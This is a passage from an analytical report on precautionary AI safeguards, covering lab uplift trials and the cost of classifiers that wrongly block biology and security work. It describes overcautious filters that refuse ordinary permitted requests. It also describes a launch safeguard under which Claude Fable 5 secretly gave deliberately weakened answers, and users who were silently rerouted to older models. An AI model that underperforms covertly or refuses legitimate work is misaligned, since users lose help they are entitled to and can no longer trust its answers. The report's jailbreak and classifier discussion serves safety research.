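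Other limits make it unclear whether the trial overstates or understates the danger. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, as a real attacker would. But an attacker might have more time, more skill or better tools built around the model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### What experts had predicted

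Developers often ask experts to interpret unclear test scores. This would correct for inflated scores if the experts judged real-world usefulness well, but most of them overestimated it in this trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the group with AI models would finish the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8 and 16 percent. This ranking is uncertain because the groups were small.

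The forecasters overestimated novices as well as AI models, since even the internet group did worse than they expected. They erred partly because they underestimated how hard laboratory work is. That matters for capability thresholds, because someone who thinks novices already have much of the skill they need will see more danger in a model that explains things well.

Learning the result did not change the respondents' view of the overall risk much. Parry and colleagues had asked how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI models made success five times as likely, their median rose to 0.7 percent. They regarded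 such trials as relevant evidence, but saw laboratory skill as only one part of the risk.

### Large gains on computer-based tasks

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. Novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI models beat the experts, who had worked without AI.

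Both studies used models of largely the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the tasks were different. AI models are good at answering written questions, and a novice can pass on the answer without understanding it, but handling cells or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong takes practice. The AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so on some tasks the novices made the results worse.

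The study by Zhang and colleagues has its own weaknesses. Ten people without a scientific background did most of the written tests, sometimes with AI models and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who had scientific training, did the coding tasks, typically one each. Some participants found questions from two of the tests online. Everyone knew whether they had AI help, which may have affected how hard they tried. These weaknesses might have inflated the fourfold effect, but they seem unlikely to account for all of it.

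So both findings can be correct. Computer-based tests measured a real ability, but it would be a mistake to assume the same gain in a laboratory. Virology quiz scores can be misread in the same way, and here the error would be large, since the gain was about fourfold on the computer and perhaps 1.4-fold in the laboratory. A developer with only the computer-based result would have had a strong reason to activate safeguards, while one with only the laboratory trial would have had a fairly good reason to doubt that they were necessary. The thresholds cover planning as well as laboratory work, so neither result alone can settle whether the safeguards were needed.

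### The zone of ambiguity

Quick tests no longer show that the risk is low, but trials haven't shown that it is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company's thresholds were much less clear than it had expected, and it thinks the science of testing can't yet give conclusive answers. This uncertainty also makes it harder to persuade others to act.

Part of the problem is timing. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, says companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and developers released four new leading models while participants were still in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about nine months after the Opus 4 activation, and by then Anthropic had released the stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

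Because of this delay, a trial can confirm a current alarm much more easily than it can dismiss one. If a trial finds that last year's models give novices dangerous help, the alarm about this year's models is probably correct too, since they are probably at least as capable. But if last year's models gave little help, this year's may have improved, so the trial doesn't settle whether the newest alarm is false. It can still show that a past alarm was false, but by then the developer may have little practical reason to care.

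Developers can still use older results. When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it considered early findings from the Active Site trial, even though the participants had used earlier Gemini models. It treated the findings as a useful signal alongside its own tests and expert questioning. How well such a result applies to a newer model depends on how much that model has improved at the things that held novices back, which the quick tests measure poorly.

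In the METR article, the organiser proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quick tests, which developers would still run on every model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, and he considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. He accepts that this schedule would leave companies uncertain for months at a time. That is tolerable only if they can tighten safeguards after release and the stakes in the meantime aren't too high. The proposal also wouldn't help much with the next threshold up, which concerns teams of experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success is harder to define.

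### False, early or undecided

Google's activation for Deep Think is the strongest candidate for a false alarm, though there is doubt about which definition Google used. The alarm also doesn't seem to have been just a few months early, because the next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, was also below the critical level and did not even reach the revised alert threshold. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google held back a much later model, Gemini 4 Argon, but a restriction in September 2026 is weak evidence about a model from August 2025.

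It is undecided whether the activation for Claude Opus 4 was a false alarm, though the evidence leans towards yes. The model's uplift in the planning exercise was below Anthropic's own threshold, and the laboratory trial makes a large effect on novices unlikely. But there is no agreed number for "significantly assist". The trial's best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, and someone who considers that significant could still call the alarm correct.

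Anthropic's later models have more plausibly crossed the lower threshold. By June 2026 the company was finding it hard to place Claude Mythos 5 below the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons. A model near that threshold has quite possibly passed the lower one, in which case the Opus 4 alarm would have been early by a year or less. But much of the evidence about later models comes from tests at a computer, and the Active Site trial gives reason to doubt that such tests show what novices can do in a laboratory.

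There is less evidence about ChatGPT agent. The trial did not include it, and OpenAI has not since announced whether it had crossed the threshold. Results on the protocol questions are weak evidence that it had not. Seven months later, OpenAI found that GPT-5.3-Codex and the models it was compared with still scored below the median expert on these questions when they could not browse. If models had clearly crossed the threshold in July 2025, one might expect their successors to have beaten the median expert by then, though laboratory troubleshooting is only one of the abilities that matter.

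OpenAI's precautionary activation for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 has the strongest case for being early rather than false. One month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) announced the first use of the company's High safeguards for hacking on a general-purpose model. By September, OpenAI had found that Astra met the Critical threshold, which is higher still. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High in February. If it hadn't, the alarm was false, but OpenAI would have had to build most of the same safeguards within about seven months anyway. The case for the biology activations is weaker so far, because no developer discussed here has confirmed that a later model exceeded the biology threshold that prompted them.

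The difference between hacking and biology may come partly from how easy each is to test. Hacking takes place on computers, so a test can include the whole attack, and testers can add defenders to make the target harder. Quick biology tests leave out the physical work that seems to hold novices back. An unresolved alarm about hacking should therefore be easier to settle than one about biology, if someone still has a reason to retest the older model.

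### Safeguards that stay on

No developer appears to have withdrawn a precautionary activation. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might turn off Opus 4's safeguards if it determined that the model had not crossed the threshold. By February 2026, it had neither reported such a finding nor turned them off, and it had been improving them since the launch. OpenAI has applied its High classification for biology to successive leading models. Google came closest to a withdrawal when it cleared Deep Think, but it kept precautionary safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro, even though that model was below both the critical and alert levels.

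A developer can reasonably keep safeguards after their original justification has weakened, because it has already paid to build them and expects its next model to be more capable. The METR article recommends early activation partly for this reason. Classifiers take months to develop, and a developer that uses them early can use customers' complaints to reduce wrongly blocked requests before the safeguards become essential.

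The number of withdrawals can't serve as a count of false alarms, because a company that keeps its safeguards in place regardless of what it later learns will have no withdrawals, however many of its alarms were false. It also has little reason to pay for a careful study of a model it is about to replace. For a better record, developers would need to return to each undecided model, apply the threshold as they had worded it at the time, and publish the result. Google's finding on Deep Think is the closest example so far, but the threshold's wording had changed by then.

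## What do unneeded safeguards cost users and developers?

Developers tend to leave precautionary safeguards on, so an unneeded one can keep wasting time and money long after the evidence for it has weakened. Users lose time when a safeguard wrongly blocks a request, and some drop research or defensive security work that the model could have helped with. Developers pay for extra computing, engineering and security, and may release the model later or to fewer people. There are good figures for computing and refusals, but the evidence on the other effects is mostly complaints and company statements. Nearly all the evidence also comes from models that may well have needed the safeguards, so it indicates the losses a false alarm could cause but doesn't measure those from any particular one.

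### Computing and refusals

Many of the stricter safeguards are classifiers, like those Anthropic switched on with Claude Opus 4. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers on examples generated from written lists of permitted and forbidden content. Their first version prioritized resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass safeguards. It refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate they called impractical.

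An improved version, covering only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent, but it reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to less than 5 percent.

Sharma and colleagues partly chose the refusal rate themselves. They set limits on how many harmless requests the classifiers could block, then picked the settings that caught the most attacks within those limits. The rate also depends on which topics the classifiers cover. When they applied the improved method to biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones, it wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

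A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the extra computing by checking exchanges in two stages. The first check needs very little computing because it reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 percent of traffic, go on to a classifier that needs more. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1 percent, down from 23.7 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a consistent figure. Its new system needs 3.5 percent as much computing as the previous generation, and 3.5 percent of 23.7 is about 0.8.

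How far refusals fell is less clear. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Anthropic describes this as an 87 percent drop from the earlier 0.38 percent, but that earlier figure counts conversations, each of which may contain many queries. Cunningham and colleagues found that a previous-generation system refused 0.073 percent of queries, so the drop per query was about a third. The new system was also harder to jailbreak, so the drop did not come from weaker protection.

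A very low average refusal rate can still mean frequent refusals for a few people. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Suppose that 1 percent of all queries are about biology and that all wrongly refused queries are among them. An overall rate of 0.05 percent would then mean that one biology query in 20 is wrongly refused.

### The biology restrictions on Claude Fable 5

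Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, had much broader safeguards. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and used it for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer certain this was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

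Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's tests showed the model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", so this was not a threshold false alarm. The case is still useful for measuring the burden of broad safeguards.

Some users soon complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that sessions stopped in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*, so customers had reason to be annoyed when a fallback withheld the abilities they had chosen it for.

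Benchmarks give a rough idea of the loss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18 percent to 55.56 percent. Opus 4.8 is a strong model, so the lower score probably counts blocked questions as wrong. If so, and if the blocked questions were about as hard as the others, the safeguards blocked roughly 40 percent of all the questions.

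On Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that fell back to Opus 4.8. The combined rate was 22.0 percent, which implies that about 15 percent of tasks fell back. The five-point gap may be larger or smaller than the actual loss from falling back, because those tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

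On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the biology classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85 percent. The change mainly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or biology they were studying, and health workers who wanted help with clinical tasks. So roughly six in seven of the biology fallbacks under the original rules were for requests that Anthropic was willing to allow two months after launch. Users had the original rules for only about six weeks, because Anthropic suspended the model for nearly three weeks in June in response to a US government order.

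Professional biologists gained the least from the update. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Their loss could be large. Anthropic reported that its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, and that nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. These figures deserve some caution because the company was reporting on its own product, and a tenfold speedup in parts of the process speeds up the whole by much less. But an outside drug designer who had only Fable 5 would have got little of that gain.

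Anthropic defends the broad restrictions by arguing that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by "weeks or months", including for people who had no interest in biology. This is a good argument for Fable 5, which needed strong safeguards of some kind. It is much weaker for a false alarm, because the model is below the threshold and the developer could have released it straight away with ordinary safeguards. The developer wouldn't have known that at the time, so broad blocking may still have been a sensible choice, but it would have restricted users without giving them the model any sooner than ordinary safeguards would have.

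### What the published rates count

The published rates for how often Anthropic's safeguards intervene range from 0.03 percent to 44 percent, partly because they count different things.

| Safeguard | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| First classifiers, 2025 | about 44% | Share of traffic refused |
| Improved classifiers, 2025 | 0.38 points | Increase in the share of conversations refused |
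| Classifiers tested on Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% | Share of queries flagged |
| Fable 5 at launch | under 5% | Share of sessions with a fallback on any subject |
| Fable 5's limit on AI development | about 0.03% | Estimated share of traffic affected |
| Fable 5's August update | about 85% lower | Biology fallbacks compared with the old rules |

A session can include many requests. If every session had 20 requests and 5 percent of sessions had exactly one fallback, only 0.25 percent of requests would fall back. The session figure also includes sessions in which the safeguards were right to stop a request, so the share of sessions with a wrongly blocked request must be lower. The figure covers hacking and copying as well as biology, so reducing it by 85 percent would not give the rate after August.

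The 0.03 percent figure is for a separate restriction. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. After researchers protested, Anthropic decided within about a day to replace the hidden limit with visible fallbacks. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and have very few false positives. Making safeguards visible may therefore mean more wrongly blocked requests, at least at first. Still, a hidden safeguard does harm that the 0.03 percent figure doesn't measure, because any user working near the restricted subject has to wonder whether an answer is the model's best.

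### Security work on Fable 5

Fable 5's hacking classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The margin works like a safety buffer at a capability threshold, but applies to individual requests.

Anthropic has published a list of what the classifiers should and shouldn't block. They should block writing code that exploits a flaw, and penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They also block a large fraction of lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models could find. They should allow debugging, log analysis and responding to a break-in, and Anthropic regards any blocks on these tasks as likely false positives.

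The classifiers blocked some of that harmless work in early testing. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, told CSO that Fable 5 sent his routine incident response, detection and basic forensics work to Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's list, at least the incident response requests were wrongly blocked. One expert's first tests can't establish how common this was, but they suggest that the classifiers were reacting more to the subject of security than to signs of an attack.

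The problem got somewhat worse for programmers in late June, when Anthropic added a classifier to stop one reported jailbreak. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak had given access only to routine defensive work, so the extra blocking probably added little safety.

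According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, hacking-related content triggers fallbacks less often in the later Claude Opus 5 than in Fable 5. Opus 5's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a programmer who types nothing about security can still trigger a fallback by asking it to work on a project that contains security code.

When a safeguard blocks defensive security work, most of the loss may fall on people other than the one who made the request. If a flaw goes unfixed because a model wouldn't help find it, the people who rely on that software are exposed to harm that refusal rates don't measure, and they never learn that a safeguard contributed to it.

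### Rerouting GPT-5.3-Codex users

OpenAI activated its High safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without proof that the model had crossed the High threshold, so this case is closer to a possible false alarm than the Fable 5 case is.

The model itself refuses clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), classifiers monitor ambiguous requests, and when they detect a high risk, the system sends the whole request to GPT-5.2, an older model that is less capable at hacking. Users now see a notice when this happens.

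At first, some users had to find out for themselves that a different model was answering them. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying customer described noticing on February 12 that the model was slower and felt different, then turning on detailed logs and finding that GPT-5.2 was answering. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user complained of "false triggers" and quoted OpenAI's instructions for regaining access, which required people to verify their identity. OpenAI also promised to add notices, but until then a programmer might have spent hours trying to fix poor results without knowing that a different model had produced them.

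Some of the rerouting was apparently caused by a bug in OpenAI's system. A commenter on a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter wrote that the bug had flagged users who should not have been affected, and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. The comment didn't say how many users were flagged, and a forum comment is weak evidence. If the comment is right, these users lost access because of a software fault that a better capability evaluation or a more precise classifier would not have prevented.

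OpenAI also delayed full access to the model through its API, which lets developers build a model into their own software and run it at scale, though paying ChatGPT users got the model at once, Goldman reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (2026). Companies that wanted to automate work with the model had to wait, even if their work had nothing to do with security.

Complaints continued with later models. In July, Vaughan (2026) listed reports of blocked government software work, repeated interruptions to ordinary maintenance, and a tool that one user found "operationally unusable" for defending networks. The people affected were disproportionately security professionals and engineers who run infrastructure. The list can't show how often requests are blocked, since people whose requests go through have no reason to file a report, but the same groups appear repeatedly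 in the complaints.

A flag can block much more than one answer. The rules in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* now cover its models for security work. Under them, the company may temporarily revoke a whole organisation's access if suspicious activity passes certain limits and the organisation hasn't given each user a separate identifier. Anyone who wants access back before a seven-day period ends has to contact support. At a firm with 500 programmers, one employee's legitimate test could stop everyone from using the model for a week. If an organisation does supply identifiers, OpenAI may revoke only the affected user's access, after a human review and warnings.

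### What developers spend

Safeguards also take staff away from other work. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its hacking safeguards. It did not give the number or say what the transferred staff would otherwise have done.

Testing the safeguards costs less. For the 2025 classifiers, Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders $95,000 in total to look for jailbreaks, and estimated that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it. Cunningham and colleagues reported about 1,700 hours of testing for their final system. Their paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, whose combined salaries must have far exceeded the $95,000 in rewards.

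Developers reply that this work is worthwhile because classifiers improve with use, and the August update to Fable 5 supports that claim. But improving classifiers requires data. Anthropic began keeping all business customers' traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find and reduce false positives. It promised to log any staff access to the data, to delete almost all of it afterwards, and not to train new models on it. A customer whose contracts forbid such storage might still be unable to use these models.

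After a false alarm, the improved classifiers are of little use until a later model crosses the threshold, which may take years.

### Who trusted access leaves out

Both companies try to reduce these losses through trusted access, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that restrictions had caused friction for people doing legitimate work. The company let individuals verify their identity, invited some security teams to apply for more permissive models, and committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work. According to Vaughan, verified professionals later got less sensitive classifiers and a version of GPT-5.5 that was less restricted on defensive tasks.

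Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend networks and infrastructure, and planned a separate scheme for a few biology researchers. According to its August announcement, Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in that field access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

These schemes can restore much, but not all, of what the safeguards took away from the people who are admitted. OpenAI grants approval for a particular person or service, project, model and product, so a consultant may have access for one job and not for the next. Verifying an identity does not by itself give access to the specialist models. The customer in *Ask HN* had apparently been through verification but still wrote of the rerouting that "it's back today".

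People without an institution behind them are likely to lose the most. An independent researcher, a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may have a good reason to use the model but little proof to show a reviewer. Location can matter too. When Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 in late June, it started with a set of US organisations while it was still discussing access for foreign partners with the government. People whose work only occasionally involves security or biology also lose out. A web developer who fixes a login page twice a year probably won't apply for special access, and so will get worse help with that work.

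Trusted access therefore reduces the burden of a false alarm mostly for large organisations and established professionals, who are easiest to vet. It also takes time to set up. Two months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic still described access for professional biologists as a gap it intended to close.

### What three months might cost

Suppose a developer puts stricter safeguards on a new model for three months because it can't rule out that the model has crossed a capability threshold, and the model turns out to have been below it. Assume also that ordinary safeguards would have blocked none of the requests counted here, and that no later model needs the work done on the stricter ones. In those three months, customers spend $1 billion on the model and hold 200 million sessions of 10 requests each. Running the model costs $500 million.

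The table compares narrow safeguards, like Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, with broad ones, like those on Fable 5 at launch. The percentages for computing and blocking come from Anthropic's published figures, and the other numbers are invented.

| Cost | Narrow safeguards | Broad safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing, 1% of running costs | $5 million | $5 million |
| Wrongly blocked requests, $5 each | 0.05% of requests: $5 million | One request in 5% of sessions: $50 million |
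| Engineering staff | 30 people: $3 million | 60 people: $6 million |
| Research and defensive work not done | 2,000 professionals: $5 million | 20,000 professionals: $52 million |
| **Total** | **about $18 million** | **about $113 million** |

The estimates count each blocked request as $5, or five minutes of a user's time at $60 an hour, and assume that every blocked request is harmless. They assume that engineers cost $400,000 a year each and work on the safeguards full time. They also assume that each affected professional loses two further hours of work a week for 13 weeks, at $100 an hour, and never recovers them. The broad estimate is probably too high for blocked requests, because Fable 5's rate was below 5 percent and included some requests that the safeguards were right to stop. Neither total includes the cost of extra security against theft of the model.

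Improvements in classifiers greatly reduce the cost. With the 2025 version's 23.7 percent overhead, the extra computing alone would cost about $119 million, more than the total for broad safeguards. Trusted access would save less. If it fully restored the model for half of the 20,000 professionals after the first month, their loss would fall from $52 million to about $35 million.

Delaying the model would also cost the developer about $38 million a week in sales after running costs, if customers bought nothing else from it in the meantime. Three weeks of delay would cost about as much as three months of broad safeguards, even before counting what users lost by waiting. If the developer believes it must either block broadly or wait for better classifiers, blocking broadly can easily be cheaper.

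The $52 million figure for professional work is the least reliable because it values every lost hour at an ordinary wage. If a safeguard kept one of those professionals from finding a serious software flaw before attackers did, that loss alone could exceed everything else in the table.

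## What does it cost when governments act on an overstated capability?

A false alarm can last longer once the law is involved. A developer can drop a voluntary safeguard at any time, but only officials or courts can lift a legal duty or a government order, and that may take months. Few legal duties currently depend directly on capability scores. The main AI safety laws apply to models that took a very large amount of computing to train, and leaked test questions don't change that amount. But scores already play a limited role in these laws, and bills before the US Congress would let the government block a release based on evaluators' findings.

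### The EU's systemic-risk class

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

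A test score can make this presumption harder to rebut, although it can't trigger it. A developer notifying the Commission may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and guidelines from July 2025 allow it to cite benchmark results as support. Suppose a company trains a mediocre model using twice the computing that triggers the presumption. On clean tests the model would score well behind the leaders, which would help the company's case. If leaked answers raise its scores to the leaders' level, the company loses its best argument, much as an inflated score on a rule-out test removes evidence of safety.

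The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's benchmark and evaluation results along with its size, training data, number of users and other factors, so an inflated score can contribute directly to a false alarm. The most exposed developers are probably small companies whose models do surprisingly well on public tests for the computing they used.

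Developers of models in this class must evaluate them, including by attacking them as someone trying to misuse them would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company like Anthropic already does most of this work, so a wrong classification would mainly add paperwork, but a small company might have to hire its first evaluation team.

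A developer must wait six months after designation before asking for reassessment, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. Evidence that test answers had leaked would probably qualify. If the developer found the leak after one month, it would still have the duties for at least five more months, and then until the Commission decided. If the Commission kept the designation, the developer would have to wait another six months before asking again.

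Measured capability matters more in the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories define tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and allow a safety margin when deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must withhold or restrict the model. An inflated score could therefore delay a European release, even though the Act's presumption depends on computing power.

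Official estimates cover very little of this cost. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. The estimate doesn't include the rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later, and scaling it up to a model that cost hundreds of millions to train would be meaningless.

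### California and New York

California's SB 53 also uses a computing-power threshold, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, update it every year, and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to ZwillGen (2025), a law firm. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

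A test score can create a legal duty under SB 53, because the law penalizes a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, though a score can't bring a developer under the law. Suppose a framework promises strict safeguards for any model that scores above 60 on a hacking test, and a lenient grader raises a model's score from 57 to 62. The company would have to apply the safeguards or risk a penalty, even if its staff suspected the grader was too lenient. A company has more room to discount a suspicious score if its framework leaves the decision to a committee, as OpenAI's does.

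The company can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That makes a false alarm easier to correct, but it would let a company weaken its rules when a correct alarm became inconvenient.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An inflated score could have been direct evidence for blocking a release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after she and legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the text much closer to California's law. From January 1, 2027, developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

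California may soon go further. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and use, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on these proposals, and that Newsom plans an executive order so that agencies can prepare before any bill passes. If the bills pass, capability test results would have much more legal weight in California than they have now.

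### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the US government acted against two models without a law written for that purpose. It was concerned about an alleged weakness in their safeguards, not an inflated score, so the case is evidence only of the harm a sudden official response can cause.

On June 12, three days after releasing the public Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive, a type of order that normally limits the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

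The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

The government cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could get around the models' safeguards and misuse them, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic said Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. If officials believed that the public version might expose those abilities, they had a reason to stop access before investigating, since withdrawing the model later could not undo an attack. This reasoning resembles that behind a developer's precautionary activation. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to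 withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If those requests came before the order, the government had tried a milder measure first.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company did not think the alleged weakness justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair and clear process based on technical facts. The complaint about missing details seems the strongest, because a company can't fix or dispute a problem it has to guess at. Even if officials had intelligence they couldn't put in a letter, they could have briefed the company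 confidentially.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1, after the public had been without it for 19 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

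Anthropic gave no figure for its losses in its announcements. For a rough sense of scale, switching off the model for 19 days in the earlier invented example would stop about 420 million requests, roughly 40 times as many as broad safeguards would block in three months. In both cases, users could switch to an older model, as Fable 5's users could in June, so many of those requests would still get an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

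### What remained after the order

Some effects of the order remained after it was lifted. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with help from its technical staff. It also promised computing power for government research and quick notice of serious misuse. Anthropic presented these commitments as partly a continuation of its existing work.

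Some of these terms may be useful anyway, since officials who have tested a model before its release are less likely to be alarmed by an unfamiliar report about it afterwards. But a company has little power to refuse terms while its main product is switched off, so its agreement is weak evidence that they were worthwhile. Fable 5 also came back with a filter that blocked more harmless requests.

Other companies had to react too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks cost money and intrude on users' privacy, but they could let a company obey a similar order without cutting off everyone. Bove adds that the risk of another shutdown could complicate Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Investors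 would have to allow for that risk even if the government never used the power again.

### How hard each measure is to undo

| Measure | Who can end it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safeguard | The developer | At any time |
| Promise in a framework under SB 53 | The developer | By changing the framework and publishing the reasons within 30 days |
| EU presumption based on computing | The European Commission | By accepting the developer's argument that the model poses no systemic risk |
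| EU designation | The European Commission | On request with new reasons, after at least six months |
| June 2026 export controls | The US Commerce Department | By its own decision, which took 18 days |

Developers have left their voluntary safeguards on, although by these rules those should be the easiest to reverse, while the government withdrew its order in less than three weeks. One likely reason for the difference is that a shutdown affects every user at once, so customers, the company and the agencies that use the model all push to end it. A filter that blocks one request in 2,000 creates little such pressure.

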